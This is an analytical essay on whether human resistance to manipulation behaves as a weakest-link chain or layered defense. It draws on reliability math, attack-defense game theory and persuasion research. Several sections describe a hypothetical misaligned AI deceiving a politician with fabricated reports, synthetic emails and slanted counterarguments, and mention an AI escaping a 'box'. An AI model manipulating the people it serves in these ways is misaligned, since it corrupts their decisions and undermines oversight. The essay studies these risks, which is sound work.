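# Whether human defenses against manipulation form a weakest-link system or defense in depth

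## The claim that one working lever is enough

A weakest-link system fails as soon as any one of its parts fails, as a chain does when one link snaps. Defense in depth has several layers, all of which must fail before an attack succeeds, as when a burglar has to get past a fence, a locked door and a safe. Engineers and security specialists use both ideas to judge how well systems withstand faults and attacks. Some writers on AI risk think the human mind is a weakest-link system, so a person who wants to avoid manipulation has to guard against every appeal that might work, while the manipulator needs only one that does. Others think that people's habits of doubting, arguing back and asking around make the mind harder to breach than this view implies.

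Suppose a government official has relied on the same colleague for years. An adviser, human or AI, wants the official to stop trusting that colleague, who has done nothing wrong. The adviser could try flattery, saying that only someone as perceptive as the official would have noticed the signs. Fabricated expense records might work, or a warning that the official must act before tomorrow's vote. Or the adviser could get several people to mention the same doubt in the same week, so that it looks like common knowledge.

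The adviser in this case is the attacker, and the official is the target. An attacker is any human or AI that tries to change a target's belief or decision for the attacker's own ends. Flattery, forged records, urgency and apparent consensus are levers, or ways of moving a target. Each lever has many variants, which are different versions of a message or approach. For example, the forged records could show padded expenses or secret meetings. The official's layers are the checks that an attempt must get past to influence the decision. The official may wonder why the adviser is raising the matter now, look for holes in the records, or show them to a friend.

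How hard this is for the adviser depends on the success threshold, which is how large a change in belief or behavior an attacker needs to succeed. If the adviser only wants the official to leave the colleague out of one meeting, a passing doubt is enough. To get the colleague dismissed, the adviser must create a belief firm enough to survive the colleague's denial. The same forged record can therefore meet the first threshold but not the second, so saying that people are easy or hard to persuade means little without saying what they are being persuaded of.

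### The case for extreme persuasiveness

Cody Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, gives a longer version of this case. Rushing, who works on AI security at Redwood Research, imagines a busy politician whose AI, which has given good advice until now, reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been away a lot. An AI-fabricated think tank report shows the adviser's foreign policy suggestions repeatedly going wrong. Emails, some of them synthetic, arrive from constituents demanding action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments available. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state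 had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

Rushing concludes from this that the AI "only needs to succeed occasionally on specific decisions", whereas people may have to stay vigilant all the time. This is partly because there are many ways to influence belief. Rushing lists eight things that shape it: the source's track record, the beliefs of people nearby, the beliefs of authorities, how often a person hears a claim, what would make that person richer or more powerful, what fits an existing identity or gives comfort, evidence, and the person's own efforts to find the truth. Rushing thinks a powerful AI could turn most of these to its advantage, and that truth-seeking would be the hardest to exploit. The AI could also influence the target indirectly, through allies, constituents and social media.

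The claim is narrower than its title suggests. Rushing sets the threshold at "slightly crazy" beliefs, such as the disloyalty of a trusted adviser, and does not argue that an AI could convince people that 1+1=3. The claim concerns AIs that outperform humans at every remote job, may collude with one another, and face no countermeasures. The persuasion in the story also depends heavily on trust. The politician finds six sources that corroborate the accusation, and all six lead back to the same AI. This differs from trying one lever after another until one works.

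A commenter on the essay objected that the danger it describes is officials deferring to competent machines, which hardly depends on skill at persuasion. The commenter compared AIs to human technical advisers, who often slant their advice and have real influence, yet have not been deadly to democracies. Rushing replied that human advisers have found it difficult to influence many decision-makers, who still did nearly all the important thinking themselves. He added that much of what officials read would reach them through an AI.

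The worry predates today's AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered confining a dangerous AI to a "box", with no direct access to the outside world, and letting it only answer questions. He expected it to get out eventually because "Human beings are not secure systems", as quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*

Persuasion also figures in a more abstract argument from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. If so, humans who start with 99% of the world's resources can hope to end up with about 99% of the influence.

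Persuasion could break the assumption in two ways. "Persuasion as fragility" concerns an AI that serves a person by doing whatever that person wants. An attacker can redirect such an AI without tampering with it, by changing what the person wants, so the person's openness to conversation also has to be defended. Talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions would prevent this, but few people would accept that restriction. "Asymmetric persuasion" is the possibility that people are easier to persuade of some conclusions than others. If it is easier to convert people to a simple creed, such as that the universe should be as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values, the creed's supporters can spread it by persuasion in a way their opponents cannot copy.

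In a thought experiment that goes with asymmetric persuasion, a brute-force search could find an argument that converts someone to such a creed. The argument is hypothetical. The scenario shows the one-lever claim in its purest form, because the attacker needs only a supply of candidate arguments and a way to tell which one works, without any insight into the target.

Ginis and Klein, in *VUB professor Vincent Ginis in De Standaard*, say a crude version of this search is already happening. They describe scams, clickbait and A/B testing as brute-force attacks on the human mind, like cracking a password by trying endless combinations. In A/B testing, a company shows different versions of a message to different people and keeps whichever does better. They add that the targets are often the last to realize what has happened, because people whose beliefs have shifted tend to justify the change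 afterwards. The password comparison is weaker for one person than for a crowd, because trial and error across a population finds messages that work on somebody, and our official may not be that person. Ginis and Klein also concede that software has an intended function and human thinking does not, which makes it far less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins.

### The case for a low ceiling

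Skeptics start from how people react when they notice someone trying to change their minds. They point out that hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. Training improves a salesperson up to a fairly modest level, after which success depends mainly on finding the right audience and making many attempts. Famous politicians generally rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and it is hard to find one who did so again in a quite different political setting.

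The skeptics infer that persuasion has a low skill ceiling, a level beyond which more ability brings little gain. Tic-tac-toe has a very low ceiling, since any careful player can force a draw, while chess has a high one, and its fixed rules and clear results let players keep improving. Persuasion is noisy, so nobody can be sure why an attempt worked, and people resist when they sense hostility. On this view, an AI might be far more intelligent than any human and still be only somewhat better at talking an unwilling official into something.

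One reply is that the best persuaders so far may not have reached the limit of what is possible. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect the limit to be much higher. A stronger reply is that different persuaders succeed with different people, so a system that combined all their methods and chose the right one for each target could succeed with most people without inventing new methods or making any existing one more effective.

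Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems out-persuade even champion debaters in text conversations, so part of the dispute is now out of date. The ceiling on persuasion in that medium is above the best human performance. The skeptics' point about resistance still holds, since people who sign up for a study have little reason to treat the persuader as an enemy.

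They also expect people to adapt. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong forum post about how an AI might gain political power, reports the view of the writer's friend that humans, unlike software, adjust to new exploits and that society pushes back. The writer replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took power all the same, and that an AI could back many human proxies and give more support to those who make progress. The post lists appeals that can manipulate people, among them romantic love, religious awe and a feeling of intellectual superiority, and finds aspects of them in the attachments some users have formed to chatbots. The writer's reply has some weight for nations but less for the case of the official, because an attacker who will settle for any of a thousand people can fail with most of them, while the adviser needs to persuade this one. A commenter on the post suggested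 a method that does fit a single target, which is to simulate the person closely, try many arguments on the simulation and see which tend to work.

One informal experiment also offers some support to both sides. *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion*, by a newsletter writer for the prediction market site Manifold, describes a market he opened on whether its users could persuade him to resolve it as YES. He promised to try very hard to resolve it as NO. The market closed at the end of June 2025. A couple hundred traders took part, and many of them tried to persuade him. They threatened him with bad ratings and offered him play money and cat pictures, and one said he would cut off his toes. Another user sent long messages every day, alternately aggressive and conciliatory, and eventually met him in person. He held out for weeks but gave in after a last day of frantic appeals and about $4,000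 in pledges to charity. He guessed afterwards that he would have put the crowd's chances at 20% at the outset.

He said the combined efforts persuaded him, which is not quite the same as one lever working. He also concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other side pushed back. But that resistance came from traders who wanted the market to resolve as NO, so it shows little about whether pressure makes a target more resistant. A reader objected that peer pressure has the opposite effect, with each person who joins in drawing in the next, and that it had taken little to persuade him. He admitted that he had not wanted to be completely unpersuadable, since that would have made the experiment pointless. An official with a colleague's career at stake would have better reasons to hold out.

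### The five premises

The weakest-link argument has five premises, reconstructed here because Rushing and the others who expect extreme persuasiveness do not set out their reasoning formally.

1. There are many levers. Flattery, fear, evidence, authority and the opinions of others can all move the official, and each comes in many variants.

2. One success is enough. Once a lever has carried the official past the success threshold, the attempts that failed before it no longer matter. The engineering consultancy Arup lost $25 million in 2024, Ginis and Klein report, after a video conference deceived an employee; everyone else on the call was an AI-generated deepfake.

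3. Levers work or fail independently. Independence is the condition that the failure of one lever or layer says nothing about whether the next will fail. An official who has just seen through the flattery is, on this premise, exactly as likely as before to believe the forged records.

4. The attacker can keep trying variants at little cost. An AI can write another message in seconds, and nothing forces it to stop after the tenth or the hundredth.

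5. Failures do not strengthen the target. An attempt that falls flat leaves the official with no added suspicion, that is, no raised readiness to doubt the adviser or the next message.

If all five hold, and each lever has some real chance of working, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks with each new attempt. A patient attacker will then almost certainly succeed eventually, however weak each lever is.

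The argument needs all five premises, and the official's case shows how each of the later ones could fail. Suppose the official meets any accusation by phoning the colleague. That one habit might defeat the flattery, the records and the apparent consensus together, so independence would fail in the official's favor. If the official trusted the adviser completely, every check would fail at once, and independence would fail in the adviser's favor. If the adviser must make each new accusation in person, to someone who remembers the previous ones, trying variants is no longer easy. And if the official discovers that one record is a forgery, the adviser may never get another hearing, so having more levers to try also means having more chances to get caught. Each premise is tested separately below, but independence, the difficulty of retrying and the effect of failure matter most, since hardly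 anyone disputes that people have many weaknesses.

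## Weakest-link and layered systems, and how to calculate with them

If all five premises hold, a short formula gives the adviser's chance of success. Suppose the adviser has n levers, and lever i on its own would carry the official past the success threshold with probability pᵢ. That lever fails with probability 1 − pᵢ. Since the levers work or fail independently, the chance that every one of them fails is the product of the separate chances of failure, and the chance that at least one works is whatever is left over:

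1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply all of these together". If each of 50 levers has a 2% chance of working, the official resists any given lever 98% of the time but resists all 50 only 36% of the time, because 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. The adviser succeeds the other 64% of the time. An adviser with 35 such levers succeeds slightly more than half the time, and one with 228 succeeds 99% of the time.

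With layers, the multiplication favors the official. If an attempt gets past layer j with probability qⱼ, and the layers too are independent, it gets past all k of them with probability

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ = ∏ qⱼ

Say the adviser produces a forged expense record. The official might question the adviser's motives, look for errors in the record, compare it with the colleague's past conduct, ask a friend, and phone the colleague. If each of these checks independently misses the forgery 30% of the time, all five miss it 0.24% of the time, or about once in 400 attempts.

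A mind can be a weakest-link system with defense in depth in front of every lever. Flattery and forged records, for example, are alternative levers, and each may face its own checks. If 50 levers each sit behind five such layers, and a lever always works once it is past them, the adviser's chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)⁵⁰, or about 11%. The result depends heavily on how much each layer lets through.

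| Protection of each lever | Chance that one given lever works | Chance that at least one of 50 works |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond a 2% chance of working | 2% | 64% |
| Five layers, each letting through 20% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Five layers, each letting through 30% | 0.24% | 11% |
| Five layers, each letting through 40% | 1.0% | 40% |
| Five layers, each letting through 50% | 3.1% | 80% |

Five layers that each stop half of all attempts leave the official worse off than 50 bare levers at 2%. All these figures are illustrative, not measurements of real people.

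When each lever is very unlikely to succeed, the adviser's overall chance is close to the number of levers multiplied by the chance that one attempt passes every layer, so doubling the levers roughly doubles the overall chance. Adding a sixth layer that lets through 30% of attempts cuts that chance from 11% to under 4%, and the adviser would need more than three times as many levers to make up the loss. Extra layers therefore help the official more than extra levers help the adviser, provided that each lever has to get past separate layers and that the layers do not fail together.

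### Dikes, walls and components

The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" in a 1983 paper on how people contribute to public goods. His weakest-link example was an island ringed by dikes, where the sea comes in at the lowest point. In a best-shot system, only the strongest effort counts. The official's levers form a weakest-link system, while the layers in front of any one lever form a best-shot system, because a single layer that holds stops the attempt. Engineers call these series and parallel systems, respectively.

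Hirshleifer also examined a third case, total effort, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrated all three with city walls. If a single wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders, the city's safety depends on total effort. If the wall's height varies, safety depends on its lowest point (weakest link). If there are several walls, it depends on the highest one (best shot). With teams of programmers and system administrators in mind, Varian asked how much each member would do when everyone shares the benefit. In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the member who gains most relative to the cost does all the work while the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, the member who gains least relative to the cost sets the level for everyone.

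Some of this applies to a single official, even though one person is not a team. Varian found that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as members join, because the worst-placed member decides the outcome and a larger group is likely to include a worse one. Similarly, the more kinds of appeal a person has to resist, the weaker that person's worst defense is likely to be. An adviser who knows the official well can target that defense directly instead of trying 50 kinds of appeal in turn. Free riding matters once friends become part of the defense. Suppose the official shows the forged records to two friends. One careful check would be enough, so each friend has some reason to leave it to the other, and what looks like two layers of defense may be only one or none.

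Varian also considered an adversary whose effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must make the maximum effort while the attacker keeps attacking.

### When both sides choose where to spend their effort

In the formulas above, the probabilities are fixed. But a real adviser would look for the official's weak points, and an official who expected this would guard them more closely. Game theorists let both sides choose how much effort to put into each point, then look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

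Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled a defender who must hold several fronts against an attacker who needs to win only one. They found that the defender is at a considerable disadvantage. With enough fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even when each front on its own favors the defense, and the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight.

*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives the full equilibrium when each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the effort spent there. With n fronts, the defender is certain to fight only if holding all of them is worth at least n − 1 times as much to the defender as a single breakthrough is to the attacker. For 50 fronts, that means 49 times as much. If the two sides value winning equally, the defender fights only one time in 49. When it does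 fight, each front holds with probability 98%, as in the first example, so the attacker still breaks through 64% of the time. Counting the times the defender gives up, the attacker wins more than 99% of the time.

An official who receives advice on hundreds of matters a week, and cannot check all of it, may surrender in a similar way and stop checking any of it.

A model with layers as well as levers comes closer to the official's situation. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) analyzed a defender who must protect every group in a collection of weakest-link and best-shot groups. Whoever commits more force to a point wins it for certain, and using force lowers a side's payoff. The outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' stakes and on a measure of exposure, in which every bare point counts as 1 and every best-shot group of n points counts as 1/n.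 Fifty bare levers have a total exposure of 50, which falls to 10 if each lever is behind five layers.

The fraction 1/n arises because, in equilibrium, the defender guards at most one layer in each group, picked at random. The attacker doesn't know which one, so he has to commit enough resources to overpower all n. In the official's case, the adviser would have to forge a record that could survive an accountant's inspection, a friend's questions and a phone call to the colleague, although the official may use only one of these checks.

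Kovenock and Roberson define the defender's relative strength as the defender's stake divided by the product of the attacker's stake and the exposure. When it is below 1, the defender sometimes leaves everything unguarded. When it is above 1, the attacker sometimes does not attack. Suppose the decision matters 20 times as much to the official as to the adviser. With 50 bare levers, the official's relative strength is 0.4. The official leaves every lever unguarded 60% of the time, and the adviser succeeds 80% of the time overall. Putting five layers in front of each lever raises relative strength to 2. The official then never leaves every lever unguarded, the adviser attacks only half the time, and the adviser's overall chance of success falls to 25%.

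Depth still helps in this model, but less than in the earlier calculation with fixed probabilities. A sixth layer lowers the exposure only from 10 to about 8.3, whereas there it cut the adviser's chance by more than two thirds. Depth helps less here because guarding a layer takes resources and the attacker can respond.

Cutting the cost of producing forgeries to a tenth has the same effect as making the adviser's prize ten times larger. It would reduce the official's relative strength from 2 to 0.2 and raise the adviser's chance to 90%, even if the forgeries were no better. This matters for AI persuaders, whose main advantage may be that their work costs so little.

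When protection is uneven, attacks concentrate on the least protected lever. Suppose an official has five layers of defense against each of four levers but none against flattery. If the adviser is the stronger side, then in Kovenock and Roberson's solution the adviser chooses flattery 56% of the time and each of the other levers 11% of the time. The adviser sometimes uses the other levers because an official who expected only flattery would concentrate on resisting it.

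Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, describes a similar "substitution effect". When one component of a series system becomes harder to attack, the attacker moves to another, while the defender has to keep guarding all of them. In one example with two components, the attacker succeeds 56% of the time even though its effort costs twice as much as the defender's. But if outspending the other side on a component gives a larger advantage there, attacking is no longer worthwhile and the defender keeps the full value of the system. So a defender who has to protect every component does not always lose, even without layers.

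Hausken also compared two ways of mixing the structures and found that, other things equal, the defender prefers parallel groups arranged in series to complete series arranged in parallel. Suppose the official and a friend each see through flattery 70% of the time and forged records 70% of the time, all independently. If they discuss each lever together, they are safe when at least one of them sees through the flattery and at least one sees through the records, which happens 83% of the time. If each reaches a verdict alone, the official is safe only when at least one of them has resisted both levers, which happens 74% of the time. The official therefore gains by comparing notes on each lever before either of them has made up their mind.

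In Hausken's model, enough parallel components in each group protect the defender for any finite number of groups. The official would have to add layers of defense faster than the adviser finds new means of manipulation. But a person has only so many friends to ask and so much time before a vote.

### How people play the weakest-link game

Kovenock and colleagues tested some of these predictions on 96 students at Purdue University. An attacker and a defender divided tokens among four boxes. The attacker needed to win at least one box, the defender needed to win all four, and both lost the tokens they spent. Winning all four was worth 200 tokens to the defender. Winning at least one was worth 40 tokens to the attacker in some rounds and 80 in others. Under one rule, a player's chance of winning a box equaled their share of the tokens in it. Under the other, the player with more tokens in a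 box won it. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "defend".

When the side with more tokens in a box was certain to win it, attackers concentrated on one box or none in 89% of the low-prize rounds and 81% of the high-prize rounds, much as the theory predicts. Under the proportional rule, they should have spread their tokens over all four boxes, but they did so only 24% and 32% of the time. More than half the time, they still spent tokens on at most one box. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to a simple rule of thumb: attack only as many targets as you need to win. Following it may have lowered the attackers' earnings. After the researchers excluded players who had spent wildly, attackers who covered all four boxes earned more on average than those who chose one, although the difference almost disappeared in the full data.

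Defenders usually guarded all four boxes, and otherwise tended to guard none. When the attacker's prize was high and the higher spender always won, they left all four empty 30% of the time, compared with a predicted 37.5%. Attackers won 68% of the high-prize rounds under both that rule and the proportional rule. In the low-prize rounds, they won 51% under the proportional rule and 33% when the higher spender always won.

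This supports the idea that people who must guard everything sometimes stop guarding anything. But the students knew how many boxes there were and what each side stood to gain, and they faced a randomly chosen opponent in every round. An official who has known the adviser for years can draw on that history, but may not know what the adviser wants.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore, models computer security under repeated attacks. The attacker always targets the weakest link, but the defender is unsure which link that is. Each attack reveals a missing defense, which the defender can then add. The paper finds that spending little at first can be rational even when good defenses are available, because a defender who waits avoids paying to protect links that nobody would have attacked. How long it makes sense to wait depends on how uncertain the defender is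 and how much more it costs to add protection later.

An official could reasonably treat small deceptions in this way. Being fooled about the adviser's reasons for missing a meeting does little harm, and the official learns to check such stories next time. But waiting is a poor policy if the first successful deception gets the colleague dismissed, because the official then learns of the weakness only after the dismissal.

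### The intruder also has a dilemma

An intruder needs only one vulnerable machine to get into a company's network, so the defender has to guard every point, a problem security specialists call the "defender's dilemma". *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) describes the intruder's corresponding problem, which is that the defender needs only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. Bejtlich, who teaches network security, argued that this holds even for a single computer, and more strongly as an intrusion spreads: "the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is going to notice." He added that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which is often outside its control.

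The intruder's dilemma follows the same formula as the defender's. In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags modeled an attacker who has probability p of being caught on each attack, whether or not the attack succeeds. Over k attacks, the chance of being caught at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If each of the adviser's 50 attempts has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one exposes it is 92%.

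How much this matters depends on what happens to the adviser after exposure. Suppose exposure ends the campaign, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a 5% chance of exposure and a 93% chance of neither. The adviser's chance of succeeding within 50 attempts is then 28%, compared with 64% if the campaign could continue after exposure. More attempts would hardly help, because the chance of succeeding before being exposed can never exceed 2/7, or about 29%. If exposure didn't end the campaign, enough attempts with the same levers would make success almost certain.

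In Fultz and Grossklags's model, by contrast, an attacker who is caught pays a single fine and keeps attacking. The expected fine levels off as the number of attacks grows, since an attacker who is almost certain to be caught has little more to lose from another attempt. When all the defenders have the same level of protection, the expected gain keeps growing in proportion to the number of targets, so the attacker does best by attacking everyone or no one. A scammer who can open a new account after being caught is in a similar position. Fultz and Grossklags also note that individual users rarely have the means to identify and punish an attacker, because an investigation costs far more than a reasonable defense.

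The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay made a related argument about cyberwar in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015). They argued that easy deception on the internet does not necessarily make attacks easy, disputing a common belief that it gives attackers the advantage. An attacker who relies on staying hidden has to hold back against a complex target, since a mistake can ruin the operation or provoke retaliation. Defenders can use deception too, for example by planting bait that reveals an intruder.

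The adviser faces the same trade-off. A passing remark may get the colleague left out of one meeting, and the adviser can easily explain it away. Getting the colleague dismissed takes forged records and false witnesses, each of which somebody may check. The official can also set a trap, for example by giving the adviser a harmless false detail and watching whether it turns up in the next accusation. A cautious adviser can therefore attempt less, particularly when the success threshold is high.

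### When the models fit a person

The formula for alternative levers treats any success as final. That assumption fits a burglary better than a change of belief, which can be reversed. If the adviser convinces the official on Monday and a friend talks the official out of it on Tuesday, the lever has worked only if the vote took place on Monday. The 64% figure is right when a momentary change of mind leads to an irreversible decision, but too high when the adviser needs the belief to last.

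The layer formula applies only if the official carries out each check and each check can stop the attempt on its own. Phoning the colleague can stop it, since one convincing explanation may settle the matter, but vague unease usually cannot. If each check only makes the official a little less confident, the total-effort case fits better. Several weak doubts might then add up to a refusal, and one very strong appeal might outweigh them all. Hausken's model also requires independent components, and he treats closely connected ones as a single larger component. By that rule, five checks that all rely on documents from the adviser count as one layer.

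In the games of attack and defense, each additional point guarded is assumed to take more effort, so an official who already resists flattery must work harder to examine records as well. That is plausible for a tired official with a long list of decisions. It is less plausible for a fixed habit, such as never acting on an accusation before hearing from the accused, which guards against many kinds of manipulation with no extra effort. If the official relies mostly on such habits, Clark and Konrad's model overstates the official's disadvantage. The model understates that disadvantage if the official doesn't know that a kind of manipulation exists, because both players in the model know every front. An official who has never heard of voice cloning, for example, will put no effort into guarding against it.

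The official can learn from attacks, as in Böhme and Moore's model, only after finding out about them. A company usually discovers eventually that money is missing, but someone who has come to distrust a colleague may never discover that the reasons were false. The intruder's dilemma likewise depends on the official recognizing a trace of manipulation and connecting it to the adviser. The official can check a forged record, but flattery leaves almost nothing to check. If the adviser makes rumors seem to come from a dozen unrelated people, the official may catch one of them in a lie and still trust the adviser.

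## What an attempt must get past, and what counts as success

The adviser gains nothing from forged records if the official never opens them, doesn't understand them, or believes them but forgets them before the vote. The social psychologist William McGuire built a model of persuasion around the points at which a message can fail. His 1969 version, which Barry describes in *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, has six steps: exposure to the message, attention, comprehension, acceptance, retention and action. A longer version has twelve, with separate steps for recalling the message and deciding on the basis of it. According to the Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, a campaign that fails at any one step fails altogether.

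So the attacker has a weakest-link system to worry about too. The chance that an attempt ends in action is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of passing one step, given that the attempt has passed all the earlier ones. Here is how the forged records might fare, with invented figures:

| Step | Chance of passing it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The records reach the official | 90% | 90% |
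| The official reads them | 70% | 63% |
| The official understands what they allege | 90% | 57% |
| The official believes them | 30% | 17% |
| The belief lasts until the vote | 80% | 14% |
| The official acts on it | 50% | 7% |

Unlike the earlier formula for layers, this one does not require the steps to be independent, because each probability is conditional on what happened before. Under this formula, more skilful forgery can raise the overall chance only so far. If the official always believed the adviser's forgeries, the chance would rise from 7% to only 23%, because the records would still go unread or lead to no action as often as before.

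A change that helps an attempt at one step can hurt it at another. An alarming subject line makes the official more likely to open the message and perhaps less likely to believe it. An official who is good with numbers is more likely both to understand the forged accounts and to notice that they don't add up.

Real campaigns lose people at each step. The National Research Council's *Reducing Alcohol Abuse* (1981) describes the National Driver's Test, an American television program that let viewers discover their own faults as drivers. More than 30 million people watched it and almost 1.5 million wrote in, but only about 35,000, roughly one viewer in 860, enrolled in driving courses shortly afterwards. The organizers could still count this as a success, because enrollment was about three times the usual annual figure and many viewers presumably needed no course.

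### When people skip steps

Advertising researchers have been arguing about models like McGuire's for about a century. Barry reports that in 1925 Poffenberger thought people's reactions to an advertisement were too interwoven to separate into a chain of operations. In 1966 Palda pointed out that some people buy a product just because they know it exists, and found little evidence that a change in awareness has to come before a purchase. Vaughn later proposed that the order varies, with people sometimes acting before they form an opinion. Psychologists reached a similar view. According to the review *Psychological processes underlying persuasion*, people can learn a message without changing their attitudes, and can change their attitudes without learning the message.

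The adviser could exploit this by slipping an order that cuts off the colleague's access to files into a stack of routine papers. Suppose the stack reaches the official 90% of the time, the official gets to it in 70% of those cases, and signs the order without reading it in 40% of those. The adviser then succeeds about 25% of the time, compared with 7% for the forged records, without the official having to believe anything about the colleague. After signing, the official may even look for reasons why the order was right.

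The multiplication still works for any one route, but a shorter route has fewer factors, and the adviser chooses the route. That brings back part of the weakest-link argument, because the official has to guard against the easiest route to each decision as well as the most obvious one. If the official made a habit of reading every order before signing it, the adviser could no longer use this shortcut and would have to go back to persuasion.

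### The checks people apply to a claim

On the longer route, most of the official's layers operate at the point of acceptance. In "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues argued that humans have evolved mechanisms for avoiding misinformation. They started from the premise that communication must benefit listeners on average, or people would have stopped listening. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Pedestrians on a crowded street trust one another not to collide, but they still loosely monitor everyone's path and pay more attention when somebody starts to swerve.

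Part of this vigilance is checking the content of a claim against what one already believes. When the two conflict, people may reject the claim or revise the belief. An official who has worked with the colleague for years will find an accusation of disloyalty implausible, but may still come to doubt the colleague if the official trusts the adviser enough. The check also depends on what the official knows. An official who sat next to the colleague at last week's meeting can recognize as false a claim that the colleague missed it, but has nothing to compare with a claim about a private dinner in another city.

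Other checks concern the source. Sperber and colleagues separated competence from benevolence, because a source can know a great deal and still wish to mislead. Children as young as three or four prefer to learn from people who have been right before. An adviser with a long record of good advice passes the competence check, but the record is much weaker evidence of good motives, especially if the adviser was waiting for an important decision before misleading anyone.

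People also argue back, at least silently, though they may do so less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model tried to talk participants out of an opinion, for example about whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Participants who were told they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more than those who were told they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI's position was fixed, or that it could not really hold an opinion, so there seemed little point in trying to change it.

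The effect may not extend to every subject. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot argued for a change in immigration policy, presenting itself to some people as human and to others as an AI. The label made no measurable difference. Perhaps people who already have a view on immigration defend it against anyone, while few feel strongly about when to exercise. An accusation against a trusted colleague is more like the immigration case, although the official has never had to defend the colleague and may have no arguments ready.

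The official can also ask other people what they think. Rushing, in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, doubts that this would help much, because people have often failed to resist beliefs held by trusted or clever people around them. Rushing is also unsure that consulting a rival AI would work, since it may be unable to catch the first AI's lies. These doubts apply most strongly when the attacker can also reach the people the official consults. A friend who has never dealt with the adviser, and hears about the accusation only from the official, is harder for the attacker to influence in advance.

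Finally, the official can wait. Waiting leaves time to call the colleague and for the alarm that made the claim convincing to wear off, though it does not test the claim directly. Attackers often try to prevent this delay, which is why the adviser might insist on a decision before tomorrow's vote.

### How gullible people are

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that these checks mostly work well. He reviewed the history of propaganda, political campaigns, advertising and supposed brainwashing, and concluded that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail, or succeed by telling people what they were already inclined to believe. On his account, humans started out stubborn and became more open as they acquired better ways of judging what others told them. Tired or distracted people should therefore be harder to persuade, because they fall back on rejecting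 whatever doesn't fit their existing beliefs.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had argued the opposite, that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it, and that doubting it is a separate step that takes effort. In an experiment he and two colleagues published in 1993, participants read crime reports in which the false statements were printed in red. Some of them had to search for digits at the same time. These distracted readers recommended prison terms nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder. Readers who could concentrate recommended similar terms in both cases. If Gilbert is right, a busy official may never start to check a false statement.

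Gilbert's participants knew nothing about the crimes except what they read, so they had no earlier beliefs to check the false statements against. Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that people quickly and effortlessly reject a statement such as "soft soap is edible" because they already know it is false. The two results are consistent if distraction weakens the checks that take effort but leaves the comparison with existing knowledge mostly intact. The official would still have reason to worry, because an attacker can choose claims the target knows nothing about and make them when the target is busy.

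Two studies of hospital nurses show how much the situation affects whether people resist manipulation. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues arranged for an unknown doctor to telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer intervened. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to their colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Because the second study changed both conditions at once, it doesn't show which mattered more.

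Those who think people are gullible can also point out that these checks developed among people who knew one another. A villager who lied repeatedly became known for it, whereas an online persuader can start again under another name. They can also cite truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest until something prompts doubt. Mercier can accept a good deal of this and still deny that strangers can easily talk people into harming themselves, because he thinks many false beliefs have little effect on behavior. His example is a 2016 rumor that a pizzeria in Washington concealed a child abuse ring. Of the many people who said they believed it, some left the restaurant a one-star review and one man turned up with a rifle.

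### How much the attacker needs

The pizzeria rumor persuaded many people to repeat an accusation but only one to risk prison, so whether it counts as successful persuasion depends on where the threshold for success is set.

Most experiments on AI persuasion set a low threshold for success. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their views moved by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Simon compares this to someone mildly opposed to beer who becomes lukewarm about it after chatting with a barman, but still prefers wine.

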